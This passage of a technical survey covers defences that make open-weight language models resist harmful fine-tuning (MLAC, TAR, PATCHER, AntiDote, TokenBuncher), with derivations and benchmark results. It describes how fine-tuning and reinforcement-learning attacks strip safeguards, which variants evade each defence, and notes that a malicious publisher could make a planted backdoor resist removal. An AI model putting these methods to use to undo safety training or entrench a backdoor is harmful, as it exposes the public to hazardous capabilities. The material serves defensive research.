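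The test data were short professional biographies. The desired task was to identify the person's profession, and the task to block was to identify their gender. With the original text, even a randomly initialised network learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples, so pre-training gave an attacker almost no advantage that a defence could remove. The researchers made identifying gender harder by replacing all pronouns with "they" or "their".

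The researchers defended BERT-tiny, a very small version of the early language model BERT, with 50,000 rounds of MLAC. The attacker had 50 trials to find the best learning rate, batch size, number of steps and layers to freeze. To favour the attacker, the researchers let it compare these settings on the full evaluation set. They repeated the search with six random seeds and different samples of data.

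At every dataset size, the attacker did about as well with the defended model as with random weights. Sixteen inner steps were enough, although the attacks ran for up to 1,000 steps. Without the inner loop and calibration, MLAC is the same as an older method, adversarial censoring, which removes information about the harmful task from the features at release. Adversarial censoring had no apparent effect once the attacker fine-tuned the model. Calibration helped only modestly.

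The jump from 16 steps to 1,000 is surprising, because in the earlier one-weight example every defence eventually failed against a longer attack. That example had a bowl-shaped loss, so gradient descent always reached the bottom. Henderson and colleagues suggest that a defended network may instead start near a poor local optimum or a saddle point of the harmful loss, where gradient descent gets stuck. An attacker could escape by resetting part of the network, but would lose some of the benefit of pre-training.

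The experiment covered one tiny model and one pair of tasks, and the defender and attacker drew their examples from the same dataset. Henderson and colleagues left larger models and attackers who use adapters to future work.

### Why reversing the sign gives a different problem

MAML and MLAC look like mirror images because the main difference between their outer loops is a minus sign. But whoever does the fine-tuning wants a low loss in both cases and will choose the best procedure available. The two problems are therefore

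$$\text{fast adaptation:} \;\; \min_{\theta} \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} L\big(f(\theta)\big) \qquad\qquad \text{resistance:} \;\; \max_{\theta} \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} L_{\text{harmful}}\big(f(\theta)\big)$$

Fast adaptation needs only one training procedure that turns the starting weights into a useful model, while resistance needs every procedure that the attacker has the resources to run to fail. Suppose there are 50 such procedures, which succeed or fail independently. If each has a 10% chance of working, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one does. If a defence stops each with 99% probability, the chance that it stops all 50 is only 60.5%. Real procedures are not independent, since two that differ slightly in learning rate will usually succeed or fail together, but one that the defender did not consider may still succeed.

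Tamirisa and colleagues adapted this approach to language models and measured the effect of one such omission. When they trained the model without attacks that combine ordinary and hazardous text, such attacks raised its score on hazardous biology questions to 58.7%. When they included these attacks in training, the score after such attacks was 29.7%, not far above guessing.

A network can also learn the same facts through many internal paths. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) predicted which internal channels of a 2-billion-weight model would change most when it learned a set of forbidden facts. They then blocked updates through the top 10% of channels in each layer. The model still learned about three quarters as much through the remaining channels as it had with no channels blocked.

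Cross-entropy loss can't fall below zero, so minimising it for fast adaptation has a natural limit. The loss has no upper limit, and Tamirisa and colleagues warn that maximising it to resist adaptation can make training diverge. They also found that their defence lasted longer under attack as they lengthened the inner loop from 8 to 64 steps. A long inner loop is less useful in MAML, which trains models to adapt within a few steps.

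### What each learner wants from the gradients

A first-order approximation shows what the two outer loops do to a model. Let $g_{\text{train}}$ and $g_{\text{test}}$ be the gradients of the training and test losses at the starting weights. One step of fine-tuning changes the weights by $-\alpha\, g_{\text{train}}$. For a small step, the test loss changes by its gradient times that movement:

$$L_{\text{test}}(\theta - \alpha\, g_{\text{train}}) \approx L_{\text{test}}(\theta) - \alpha \, \langle g_{\text{test}}, g_{\text{train}} \rangle$$

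The inner product $\langle g_{\text{test}}, g_{\text{train}} \rangle$ is the product of the gradients' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. If both gradients have length 2 and the cosine is 0.5, the inner product is 2, and a gradient step with $\alpha = 0.1$ lowers the test loss by about 0.2. Training for fast adaptation aims to make the inner product large, so that what the model learns from one batch helps with another, while training for resistance aims to make it zero or negative for the harmful task.

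Differentiating the right-hand side gives the outer loop's gradient:

$$g_{\text{test}} - \alpha\,\big(H_{\text{test}}\, g_{\text{train}} + H_{\text{train}}\, g_{\text{test}}\big)$$

where each $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the corresponding loss. A step against the first term lowers the loss before any fine-tuning, and a step against the rest increases the inner product. Nichol and colleagues show that the two terms in brackets are equal on average when both batches come from the same task. The first-order approximation to the meta-gradient keeps only $H_{\text{test}}\, g_{\text{train}}$, so it exerts half as much pressure on the inner product as the exact version. Their analysis holds only when the learning rate times the number of steps is small.

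With the sign reversed for a harmful task, the outer loop raises the harmful loss at release and reduces the inner product. These two effects can conflict. In the one-weight example, the attacker minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 3)^2$. Moving the released weight from 0 to −3 raises the harmful loss from 4.5 to 18 but doubles the length of the gradient, from 3 to 6. The inner product rises from 9 to 36, so the attacker's first small step reduces the harmful loss four times as much.

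A high harmful loss at release is therefore not enough. Li, Wang and colleagues showed this using facts about authors that their model had never learned. They applied several methods that suppress knowledge, using some facts about each author, and then fine-tuned the model on different facts about the same authors. They scored how readily the model reproduced those facts on a scale from 0 to 1. With a method called RMU, the score rose from 0.03 to 0.26 after fine-tuning, and with another called NPO, it rose from 0.11 to 0.33.

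A defender can reduce the inner product by shrinking the harmful gradients or by changing their directions so that a step on one batch no longer lowers the loss on another. Shrinking them gives weaker protection, because an attacker can compensate with a larger learning rate, provided that the loss's curvature has also shrunk. If both gradients in the numerical example shrink from length 2 to 0.2, the improvement per step falls from 0.2 to 0.002, and a learning rate 100 times larger restores it. MLAC learns the simulated attacker's learning rate, so a defense that only shrinks gradients is less likely to appear successful.

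### The cost of blocking only harmful learning

A defence should block harmful learning and leave other learning alone. How far this is possible depends on the angle between the gradients. Let $h$ and $b$ be gradients of length 1 for a harmful and a benign task, with cosine $c$. Suppose the defence prevents any movement along $h$. A benign update then loses its component in that direction and becomes $b - c\,h$. Its first-order progress on the benign task is

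$$\langle b,\; b - c\,h \rangle = 1 - c^2$$

compared with 1 for the full update. With a cosine of 0.8, only 36% of the benign progress remains. With a cosine of 0.5, 75% remains, and at 0 the defence costs nothing.

The same cosine also measures the accidental damage from benign fine-tuning. If the cosine is 0.8 and the model has no defence, a benign step makes 80% as much first-order progress on the harmful task as a harmful step of the same size.

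The real reduction in benign progress is probably larger, because harmful gradients vary from batch to batch and a defence has to block many directions. Blocking two perpendicular directions that each have a cosine of 0.6 with the benign gradient leaves only 28% of the benign progress. However, in a model with billions of weights, the gradients of unrelated tasks may have cosines close to zero.

Measurements of selectivity are mixed. Li, Wang and colleagues' defence pushes selected units into a range where their output hardly responds to their input, so little gradient passes through them. This reduced the units' average response by about 23–24% on forbidden text, but also by 11% on ordinary text.

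Both they and Tamirisa and colleagues tested whether their defended models could still learn economics:

| Defended model | Economics accuracy, before → after fine-tuning | Same model without the defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B, biosecurity (Tamirisa and colleagues) | 59.7% → 64.7% | Not given |
| Llama-3-8B, chemical security (Tamirisa and colleagues) | 58.6% → 62.8% | Not given |
| Llama-3.2-1B (Li, Wang and colleagues) | 43.5% → 44.6% | 44.7% → 45.0% |
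| Llama-3.2-3B (Li, Wang and colleagues) | 60.9% → 63.6% | 62.7% → 63.8% |
| Qwen3.5-2B (Li, Wang and colleagues) | 66.0% → 64.1% | 65.2% → 64.4% |

Four of the five defended models improved, and the fifth got worse with or without the defence. The safeguards also mostly survived. In the biosecurity model, accuracy on hazardous questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. When Li, Wang and colleagues attacked Qwen3.5-2B after the economics training, their extraction score was only slightly lower with the defence (5.1%) than without it (6.5%). *Gradient Immunity* (2026) reports that its safeguard still separated safe from harmful requests after benign training, although the best threshold between them moved.

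Economics is an easy test, because it probably has little in common with biological weapons. Fine-tuning for medicine or vaccine research would test selectivity better, because both draw on much of the same knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that users whose data include restricted material may get a model that performs poorly in general. The profession task in the MLAC experiment is even weaker evidence, because the outer loop trained on it directly. Henderson and colleagues left open whether a defended model can still learn desired tasks that it has not trained on.

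### Learning correctly from corrupted examples

Some meta-learning research aims for both fast adaptation and robustness. In this setting, the person fine-tuning the model is honest, but an adversary tampers with the data. *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners* (2022) distinguishes data poisoning, in which the adversary tampers with the support set (the few examples the model learns from), from attacks on the query set (the inputs it must then classify).

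Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*, dealt mainly with the query set. Their method, adversarial querying, fine-tunes on clean examples in the inner loop. The outer loop then applies adversarial training to the fine-tuned model, altering the query images to raise its loss and updating the starting weights to lower it. The researchers compared this with other methods on photographs, with five examples of each class to learn from:

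| Training method | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on attacked images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary meta-learning | 73.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, then fine-tuning | 39.1% | 25.3% |
| ADML | 47.8% | 18.5% |
| Adversarial querying | 57.9% | 31.5% |

ADML, from *Adversarial Meta-Learning* (2018), uses both clean and altered images in both loops, so it comes closer to the problem of learning from corrupted examples. Goldblum and colleagues also tried altering the support images in their own method. With MAML, this reduced accuracy from 23.1% to 22.6% on attacked images and from 33.5% to 30.0% on clean ones.

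Poisoned support sets have been harder to defend against. *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data* (2021) trained models on the worst support examples it could find. After this training, it could no longer find damaging examples for the training tasks, but it concluded that existing methods do not easily solve the problem.

None of these methods protects an open-weight model from harmful fine-tuning. Their outer loops reward successful adaptation, so an attacker who supplies clean examples of a harmful task would benefit as much as anyone else.

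### Resistance to later corrections

A safeguard that resists fine-tuning may also make the model harder to correct. A developer might discover after release that the model refuses legitimate medical questions, or that its safety training taught it something false. If the safeguard blocks updates in that area, the developer can't fix the problem with further training.

Ordinary safety training has nearly the opposite problem. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that language models are elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to pull them back towards their behaviour after pre-training. In their theory, a small amount of new training changes how well a model fits each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If the pre-training data is 10,000 times larger than the safety data, the fit to the safety data changes roughly 10,000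 times as much as the fit to the pre-training data. The result depends on an assumption about how the data are distributed, which they say needs more empirical study.

Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safety training were safer at first, but deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. The researchers found the same pattern with positive and negative film reviews. The initial decline was faster in larger models and in models with more pre-training.

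They also saved models at three stages of fine-tuning and trained each on answers from the others. Moving back to an earlier stage gave a lower training loss than moving forward in all 27 comparisons, though in one the losses were nearly equal, at 0.1719 and 0.1721. This is weaker evidence of elasticity, because the loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, and the answers differed between the two directions.

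*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to individual examples. According to the paper, the examples most likely to make a model return to earlier behaviour are those with large gradients, where its predictions differ most from the fine-tuning targets.

If Ji and colleagues are right, further training can easily undo a correction made by light fine-tuning, whether an attacker or an ordinary user does the training. Making the correction last would require the same kind of resistance to training that makes mistakes hard to fix.

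The original developer can avoid this conflict by keeping a private copy of the undefended weights, correcting that copy, and applying the defence again. This takes more computation and doesn't correct copies that people have already downloaded. Users who have only the defended weights can't do the same. A malicious publisher could also plant a backdoor and use the same training methods to make it resist removal.

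## Simulating the fine-tuning attacker during training

Henderson and colleagues made a tiny classifier resist fine-tuning by attacking copies of it during training. This is harder for a language model with billions of weights because the outer loss that worked for a task with two possible answers works badly for generated text, and every simulated attack is itself a training run that takes a lot of compute.

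Researchers tried the idea on image models first. IMMA (2023) prepares a text-to-image model so that common fine-tuning methods are less effective at teaching it to copy an artist's style or produce banned content. SOPHON (2024), by Deng, Pang and colleagues, covers small image classifiers and image generators. It alternates between updates that preserve the model's normal abilities and updates that make simulated fine-tuning fail on a restricted kind of data.

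Neither SOPHON nor MLAC, the method Henderson and colleagues used, worked well on text. Tamirisa and colleagues adapted both to Llama-3-8B to try to block hazardous biology knowledge. The undefended model scored 67.3% on ordinary MMLU questions. With SOPHON it scored 27.2%, barely above guessing, despite heavy tuning. With MLAC it scored 49.1%, and fine-tuning attacks still raised its accuracy on the hazardous questions from 31.2% to 50.6%.

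### How TAR works

Tamirisa and colleagues' own method is called TAR, for tampering attack resistance. They describe it as adversarial training in which the adversary changes the model's parameters instead of its inputs. The version for hazardous biology works as follows:

1. The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard. It pushes the model's hidden states (the internal values passed between layers) on hazardous text towards random vectors, one for each token, while training on other text as usual.
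2. The training program copies the model and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, using one of six simulated attackers. These differ in their learning rate and in their data, which may be hazardous text alone or ordinary text followed by hazardous text.
3. At regular points along this run, the program measures a tamper-resistance loss on hazardous text that the attacker has not trained on.
4. It applies the gradients from those points to the original weights, as if it had computed them there. This is the first-order approximation.
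5. It adds the gradient of a retain loss, which protects the model's other abilities, and updates the original weights.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat 750 times. The objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\text{TR}} \, \mathbb{E}_{A}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(A(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}} \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $A$ is a simulated attack and the two $\lambda$s set the balance between resistance and usefulness. The retain loss has two parts:

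$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[L_{\text{LM}}(\theta, x) + \|h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\|^2\Big]$$

The first part is the usual next-token loss on ordinary text $x$. The second keeps the hidden states $h_\theta(x)$ close to those of the model $\theta_0$ from before this phase. Matching hidden states constrains the model more tightly than matching its outputs, because many hidden states can lead to the same next token.

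Measuring the loss at several points also lets a single run of 64 steps simulate many attacks of different lengths, because each point is the end of a shorter attack. This makes horizon overfitting less likely and avoids a separate simulation for each length. Even so, training the 8-billion-weight model took eight GPUs with 80 GB of memory each.

Both phases are necessary. With the initial safeguard alone, the model scored 27.3% on hazardous biology at release but 61.6% after attacks. With the adversarial phase alone, it scored 47.3% at release and 35.5% after attacks, so an attacker could simply have used the model as released.

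### Choosing the outer loss

The obvious tamper-resistance loss is the attacker's loss with the sign reversed, as in MLAC. In Tamirisa and colleagues' tests, training with it raised the attacker's loss only for the first few steps.

The one-weight example shows how this can happen. The attacker halves the distance to 3 at every step, so their loss falls to a quarter of its previous value each time. From a released weight of −21, the losses after the first four steps are 72, 18, 4.5 and 1.1. The first step contributes about three quarters of the total, whatever the starting weight. A developer who maximises the average loss can keep raising it by releasing a weight further from 3, but the attacker still ends up near 3.

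Cross-entropy can also be high when a model is confidently wrong, like the classifier that an attacker could fix by swapping its labels. TAR instead maximises entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over all possible tokens:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. A two-answer classifier that gives the wrong answer 99% probability has an entropy of 0.06, while the maximum, 0.69, requires equal probabilities. Llama-3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so its maximum entropy is 11.76. At this maximum, the correct token is no more likely than any other, and the attacker's cross-entropy is also 11.76. To succeed, the attacker has to concentrate probability on the correct tokens, which lowers the entropy. If entropy is still high after an attack, the model has learned very little from it.

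With this loss, TAR eventually held the attacker back at all 64 simulated steps. Tamirisa and colleagues support the choice with this intuition and their loss curves, but offer no proof. They capped the cross-entropy in this comparison, so its lack of an upper limit can't fully explain the difference.

The effect also lasted beyond the simulated attack. In one test run of 1,000 steps, the attacker's loss never fell below 7, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 1 in 1,100. This result was partly luck, because independent testers found that it depended on the order of the attacker's data. Tamirisa and colleagues then repeated the attack with five different orders. The loss stayed high for the first 500 steps in every run but varied between runs after that.

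### How well TAR worked

Tamirisa and colleagues attacked each defended model in 24 or 26 ways, mostly for 500 steps, and averaged the results. The strongest of the four other defences in their main comparison was LLMU, a method for making a model forget selected material.

| Hazardous subject | Accuracy with no defence | LLMU, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | Accuracy on other subjects, no defence → TAR |
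| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

This was a large improvement in 2024, since guessing gives 25%. But TAR also lowered the model's accuracy on unrelated subjects by 7.5 to 12.6 percentage points, which would affect every legitimate user. A weaker setting of $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ kept accuracy on other subjects at 62.5% in the biology test, but accuracy on hazardous questions after attacks was 39.9%.

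Averaging over attacks also makes a defence look stronger than it is, because a real attacker needs only one attack that works. TAR's resistance varied against LoRA and against some learning rates not used in training. Training had not included LoRA either, because the simulated attackers all updated every weight. Tamirisa and colleagues expected that adding such attackers to the simulation would fix the problem, as it had for the mixed-text attack they first left out.

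Refusals were much harder to protect. For these, TAR used the loss from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers. The loss falls as the model favours the better answer in each pair more strongly, relative to a fixed reference model. TAR used refusals as the better answers and computed the loss after the simulated attacker had trained on harmful answers.

After five kinds of attack, the average attack success rate was 63.9% for the defended model, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama-3-8B. The defended model's score on a conversation test dropped from 8.1 to 6.3. It was also easier to jailbreak before anyone had tampered with it, with a success rate of 31.4% instead of 14.7%. One likely reason for the weak result is that a model trained to refuse still has the harmful knowledge, so the attacker only has to change whether the model uses it.

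### PATCHER

TAR simulates a new attack for every update of the released weights, so a longer attack adds compute to every update. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* introduces PATCHER, which runs one long attack and reuses the result.

The training program fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers for 300 steps. It then subtracts the original weights $\theta$ from the attacked ones to get an attack vector, $\delta$. For the next 1,000 updates it holds $\delta$ fixed and minimises

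$$\alpha\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

where $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the cross-entropy on safe answers to harmful requests, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The first term trains the model to answer safely after the attack, and the second to answer safely at release. The program then simulates a new attack on the updated model. Fifteen rounds take 4,500 attack steps. A fresh 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 updates would take 4.5 million.

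Reusing an attack vector introduces an error because the vector goes out of date as the model changes. In the one-weight example, an attack step from 0 moves the weight by 1.5. A developer who treats that movement as fixed will release a weight of −1.5, expecting the attack to end at 0. But from −1.5 the attack moves the weight by 2.25, so it ends at 0.75. A second round with the new vector reduces the result to about 0.38, and a third to about 0.19. Each round halves the error, so the developer has to refresh the vector periodically but not at every update.

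PATCHER's outer loss also differs from TAR's. It lowers the loss on safe answers, which can't fall below zero, and isn't designed to make the model worse at anything. The attacker's loss on harmful answers was still higher than in a model with ordinary safety training. The PATCHER team found this surprising and offered only a tentative explanation. Some instability remained, and the model sometimes produced incoherent answers with $\alpha = 1$, which drops the second term.

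### Two limits on the gradient error

The PATCHER team proved two propositions about how far the training gradient can be from the true meta-gradient. Let $z_T(\theta)$ be the weights after $T$ attack steps, and let $\hat g$ be the gradient that the developer uses. The relative error is

$$\sigma = \frac{\big\|\hat g - \nabla_\theta L_{\text{safe}}(z_{T_{\text{test}}}(\theta))\big\|}{\big\|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{safe}}(z_{T_{\text{test}}}(\theta))\big\|}$$

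where $T_{\text{test}}$ is the length of the real attack. If $\sigma$ is below 1, a small enough update is sure to reduce the loss on safe answers after the attack.

The first proposition concerns the length of the simulated attack, $T_{\text{train}}$, when this is no longer than the real one:

$$\sigma \le \eta\big(M_- T_{\text{test}} + M_+ G\,(T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}})\big) + O(\eta^2)$$

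Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $M_-$ and $M_+$ limit the curvature of the attacker's loss and the safe-answer loss, and $G$ limits the size of the attacker's gradient relative to the safe-answer gradient. The limit on the error shrinks as the simulated attack gets closer in length to the real one. If $M_-$, $M_+$ and $G$ are all 1 and the learning rate is 0.00001, simulating 300 steps of a 2,000-step attack gives an error of at most about 4%. Roughly half of that comes from the first-order approximation and would remain even if the simulation ran for all 2,000 steps. If both curvature limits are 100, the limit on $\sigma$ is far above 1, so the proposition gives no useful guarantee.

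The second proposition covers reuse. If the simulated and real attacks both last $T$ steps and the developer has already made $k$ updates with the same vector, then

$$\sigma \le B_\eta + \eta^2 M_- M_+ T k + O(\eta^3)$$

where $B_\eta$ is the error of the first-order approximation and doesn't depend on $k$. The extra error from reuse grows with the number of updates, but it is multiplied by the square of the learning rate. With the same illustrative values, $T = 300$ and $k = 1{,}000$, reuse adds 0.00003 to a $B_\eta$ of about 0.003.

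Both proofs assume plain gradient descent and an attacker whose data and learning rate the developer knows. The experiments used a different optimiser and, in most cases, different data, so the propositions explain the design but don't guarantee that it works.

### How well PATCHER worked

PATCHER's main tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. The test attacker fine-tuned every weight for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 maths problems. The table gives attack success rates on three sets of harmful requests. Each cell shows the rate for a model with ordinary safety training, then the rate for PATCHER.

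| Source of the attacker's harmful data | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BeaverTails, also used in the simulated attacks | 56.0% → 18.2% | 38.8% → 18.1% | 58.6% → 26.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4% → 37.1% | 29.8% → 18.8% | 66.6% → 47.8% |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1% → 71.4% | 25.2% → 15.7% | 71.1% → 57.3% |

The defence cut the attack success rate by roughly half or more when the attacker's data came from the same source as the simulated attacker's. It helped less with unfamiliar data, and in the worst case it made almost no difference. Larger models kept much of the benefit, but attacks on them succeeded more often without the defence. With BeaverTails data, the defence lowered the success rate on AdvBench from 90.7% to 56.4% for Llama-3-8B.

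These figures depend heavily on the judge, the language model Qwen3-Max. When the team had four other models grade the answers from the BeaverTails attack, ordinary safety training averaged between 13.5% and 21.6%, and PATCHER between 10.2% and 16.9%. PATCHER did better with every judge, but by only 3 to 6 percentage points, compared with 30 under Qwen3-Max. A student checked a sample by hand and agreed with Qwen3-Max on about three quarters to four fifths of the answers it had marked as harmful. PATCHER probably helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

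Longer simulated attacks made the model more robust. Fifty steps gave little protection, results improved quickly between 50 and 300 steps, and the gains then levelled off. The team attributes the levelling off to the simulated and real attackers training on different data, which makes their training paths diverge as the attacks get longer. Proposition 1 assumes that the data are the same, so it doesn't account for this divergence.

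Refreshing the attack vector every 500 updates instead of every 1,000 also lowered the rate on AdvBench from 18.2% to 11.0%. Refreshing it every 200 updates made little further difference.

Protection weakened as the attacker's dataset grew. The team suspects that larger datasets produce more varied paths through the space of weights, including some that the simulated attacks didn't cover. More steps on the same dataset didn't close the gap between PATCHER and the other defences.

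Several changes to the attack did more damage. With a higher learning rate, the average attack success rate was 64.4% against PATCHER and 79.9% against ordinary safety training. With LoRA and a higher learning rate, the rates were 61.0% and 67.5%. PATCHER did slightly worse than ordinary safety training against some attacks that directly trained the model away from its refusals. Its simulated attackers had all used the same learning rate and loss function, and the team suggests adding more kinds of attacker.

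PATCHER also made the model harder to jailbreak, although training included no jailbreaks. One automated jailbreak method's success rate fell from 53.5% to 15.0%, and another's fell from 95.5% to 53.5%. A model that stays safe when its weights change may also be less sensitive to unusual inputs, since both disturb the same activations.

### Generating attacks with a second network

*AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2025) replaces the simulated fine-tuning run with a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs weights for another network. The hypernetwork takes the model's internal activations on a harmful request and generates a LoRA adapter meant to make the model comply.

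The hypernetwork and the model take turns to train. While the model is frozen, the hypernetwork learns to write more damaging adapters. It is then frozen in turn, and the model learns to prefer safe answers with those adapters in place. For a request $x$ with a safe answer $y_s$ and a harmful answer $y_h$, the model's loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\log p(y_s \mid x) - \log p(y_h \mid x)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is now the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the probabilities come from the model with the harmful adapter attached. If the safe answer's log-probability is 2 higher than the harmful one's, the loss is 0.13. If it is 2 lower, the loss is 2.13. The hypernetwork trains on the same comparison in reverse.

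A separate loss protects the model's usefulness. The training program computes it with the adapter removed, so that the model isn't also learning to solve maths problems while under attack.

Generating an adapter takes one pass through a fairly small network, which requires much less compute than fine-tuning. The process is also differentiable, so the developer can avoid the first-order approximation. However, the hypernetwork doesn't follow the path that a real attacker would. It may produce damaging adapters that fine-tuning would never reach, or miss ones that fine-tuning would reach easily.

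Sanyal and colleagues tested ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion weights by fine-tuning them on data that was 20% harmful. They compared their method with several others, including Booster, which simulates a single harmful step. Harmful answers afterwards were:

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | TAR | Booster | AntiDote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1% | 28.5% | 8.8% | 5.9% |
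| Aya Expanse 8B | 39.4% | 29.8% | 9.6% | 9.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.2% | 33.0% | 13.5% | 9.8% |

The abstract describes AntiDote as up to 27.4% more robust than earlier defences. That matches its relative difference from Booster on Gemma-3-27B, where the absolute difference is 3.7 percentage points. Booster, which simulates only one step, therefore already achieved most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning.

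Sanyal and colleagues also tried 52 other attacks, including jailbreaks and direct changes to activations or weights. AntiDote did well against most of them. Booster and TAR were slightly better against prompts that hide a harmful request among harmless instructions. These prompts produce ordinary-looking activations, whereas the hypernetwork had learned to work from unusual ones.

### Attackers who use reinforcement learning

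The attackers described so far all use supervised fine-tuning and supply the answers they want the model to imitate. An attacker can instead use reinforcement learning, which requires only harmful requests and a program that scores answers. The model writes several answers to each request, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI used this approach to estimate how harmful its open-weight gpt-oss models could become.

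Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Token Buncher* that harmful fine-tuning with reinforcement learning is more dangerous than supervised fine-tuning, mainly because it damages the model less. They rewrote WMDP questions as openly malicious requests and tested Qwen2.5-7B on them before and after each attack. The supervised fine-tuning result is for the learning rate that gave the highest score on those requests.

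| Qwen2.5-7B | Malicious expert questions | Grade-school maths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before attack | 15.0% | 89.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 52.1% | 33.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 65.3% | 89.2% |

Feng and colleagues tested four defences built for supervised attacks, and each lost its effect within 50 steps of reinforcement learning.

Their own defence exploits the need for varied answers. In GRPO, one of the four reinforcement-learning algorithms they tested, the model writes a group of answers to the same request. The advantage of answer $i$, which determines how strongly training encourages it, is

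$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{s_R}$$

where $R_i$ is the answer's score, and $\bar R$ and $s_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. If four answers score 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the last has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58, so training pushes the model towards the last one. If all four are the same refusal, their scores are identical and the model has nothing to learn from.

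Feng and colleagues proved a more general limit. If $J$ is the attacker's objective and $\bar H$ is the average entropy of the model's answers, then for some constant $C$

$$\|\nabla_\theta J\| \le C\sqrt{\bar H}$$

A model that always gives the same answer to harmful requests produces no gradient. Reducing the entropy of a model's answers to a quarter only halves the maximum gradient, so the entropy has to be very low to stop an attack.

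TokenBuncher lowers the entropy of the model's answers to harmful requests, whereas TAR raises entropy on hazardous text, because the two methods defend against different attackers. TAR defends against supervised fine-tuning, where the attacker supplies the answers and wants the model to become confident in them. The reinforcement-learning attacker that TokenBuncher defends against depends on the model to come up with a harmful answer by chance.

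Minimising entropy directly on a set of harmful requests only reduced harmful answers on one test from 78.6% to 42.5%. The model still gave varied answers to some requests it hadn't seen, and the attack built on those. TokenBuncher instead uses reinforcement learning for the defence as well, rewarding low entropy on harmful requests and staying close to the original model on ordinary ones.

A second component, the Token Noiser, changes what the model outputs when an attacker suppresses its refusal. Suppose the model gives 99% probability to the first token of a refusal, 0.9% to the first token of a harmful answer and 0.1% to everything else. If an attacker suppresses the refusal, the harmful token's probability rises to 90%. The Token Noiser trains the model to spread the remaining 1% randomly over all the other tokens, so that suppressing the refusal mostly produces gibberish.

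Feng and colleagues attacked three models of 3 to 8 billion weights with four reinforcement-learning algorithms. On two sets of harmful requests, the undefended models gave harmful answers to between 43% and 86%, and the defended models always to less than 2%. On the malicious expert questions, the defended models scored below 11% after every attack. The defence slightly reduced performance on ordinary tasks. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 87.6% on grade-school maths and from 57.2% to 56.1% on a harder general-knowledge test.

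The defence also held when the attacker ran more steps, sampled more varied answers or rewarded high entropy directly. Attackers did better by training on harmful requests unlike those the defender had used, which raised the share of harmful answers to about 14%. But TokenBuncher targets only reinforcement learning, so an attacker can first use supervised fine-tuning to make harmful answers more likely, then switch to reinforcement learning. Against this attack, Feng and colleagues combine TokenBuncher with SEAM, a defence against supervised attacks, and report that the attack then ruins the model's usefulness.

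### Comparing the methods

| | Simulated attack | Variety of attackers | Outer loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TAR | 64 steps, new for each update | Six for biology, with different data and learning rates | High entropy, or a preference for refusals |
| PATCHER | 300 steps, reused for 1,000 updates | One dataset and learning rate | Low loss on safe answers |
| AntiDote | An adapter from a hypernetwork | Changes as the hypernetwork learns | A preference for safe answers |
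| TokenBuncher | None | None | Low entropy on harmful requests |

The PATCHER paper reports that ordinary safety training of the 1.5-billion-weight model took 1 hour and 35 GB of memory, while TAR took 2.5 hours and 71 GB, and PATCHER took 2.25 hours and 44 GB. A version of PATCHER that runs the attack and the defence side by side took 1.55 hours but needed 91 GB across several processors, and was slightly less robust in some tests. For a model with 12 billion weights, AntiDote needed 74 GB and Booster needed 83 GB. All of these methods use little compute compared with pre-training, so compute requirements alone wouldn't stop a large developer from simulating longer and more varied attacks.

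Transfer to unseen attacks is a bigger problem, and longer simulations don't solve it. TAR simulated a wider variety of attacks than PATCHER but was still weak against LoRA fine-tuning, and PATCHER's longer simulated attacks did little to protect against a higher learning rate. Each method worked best against attackers similar to those its developers had planned for.

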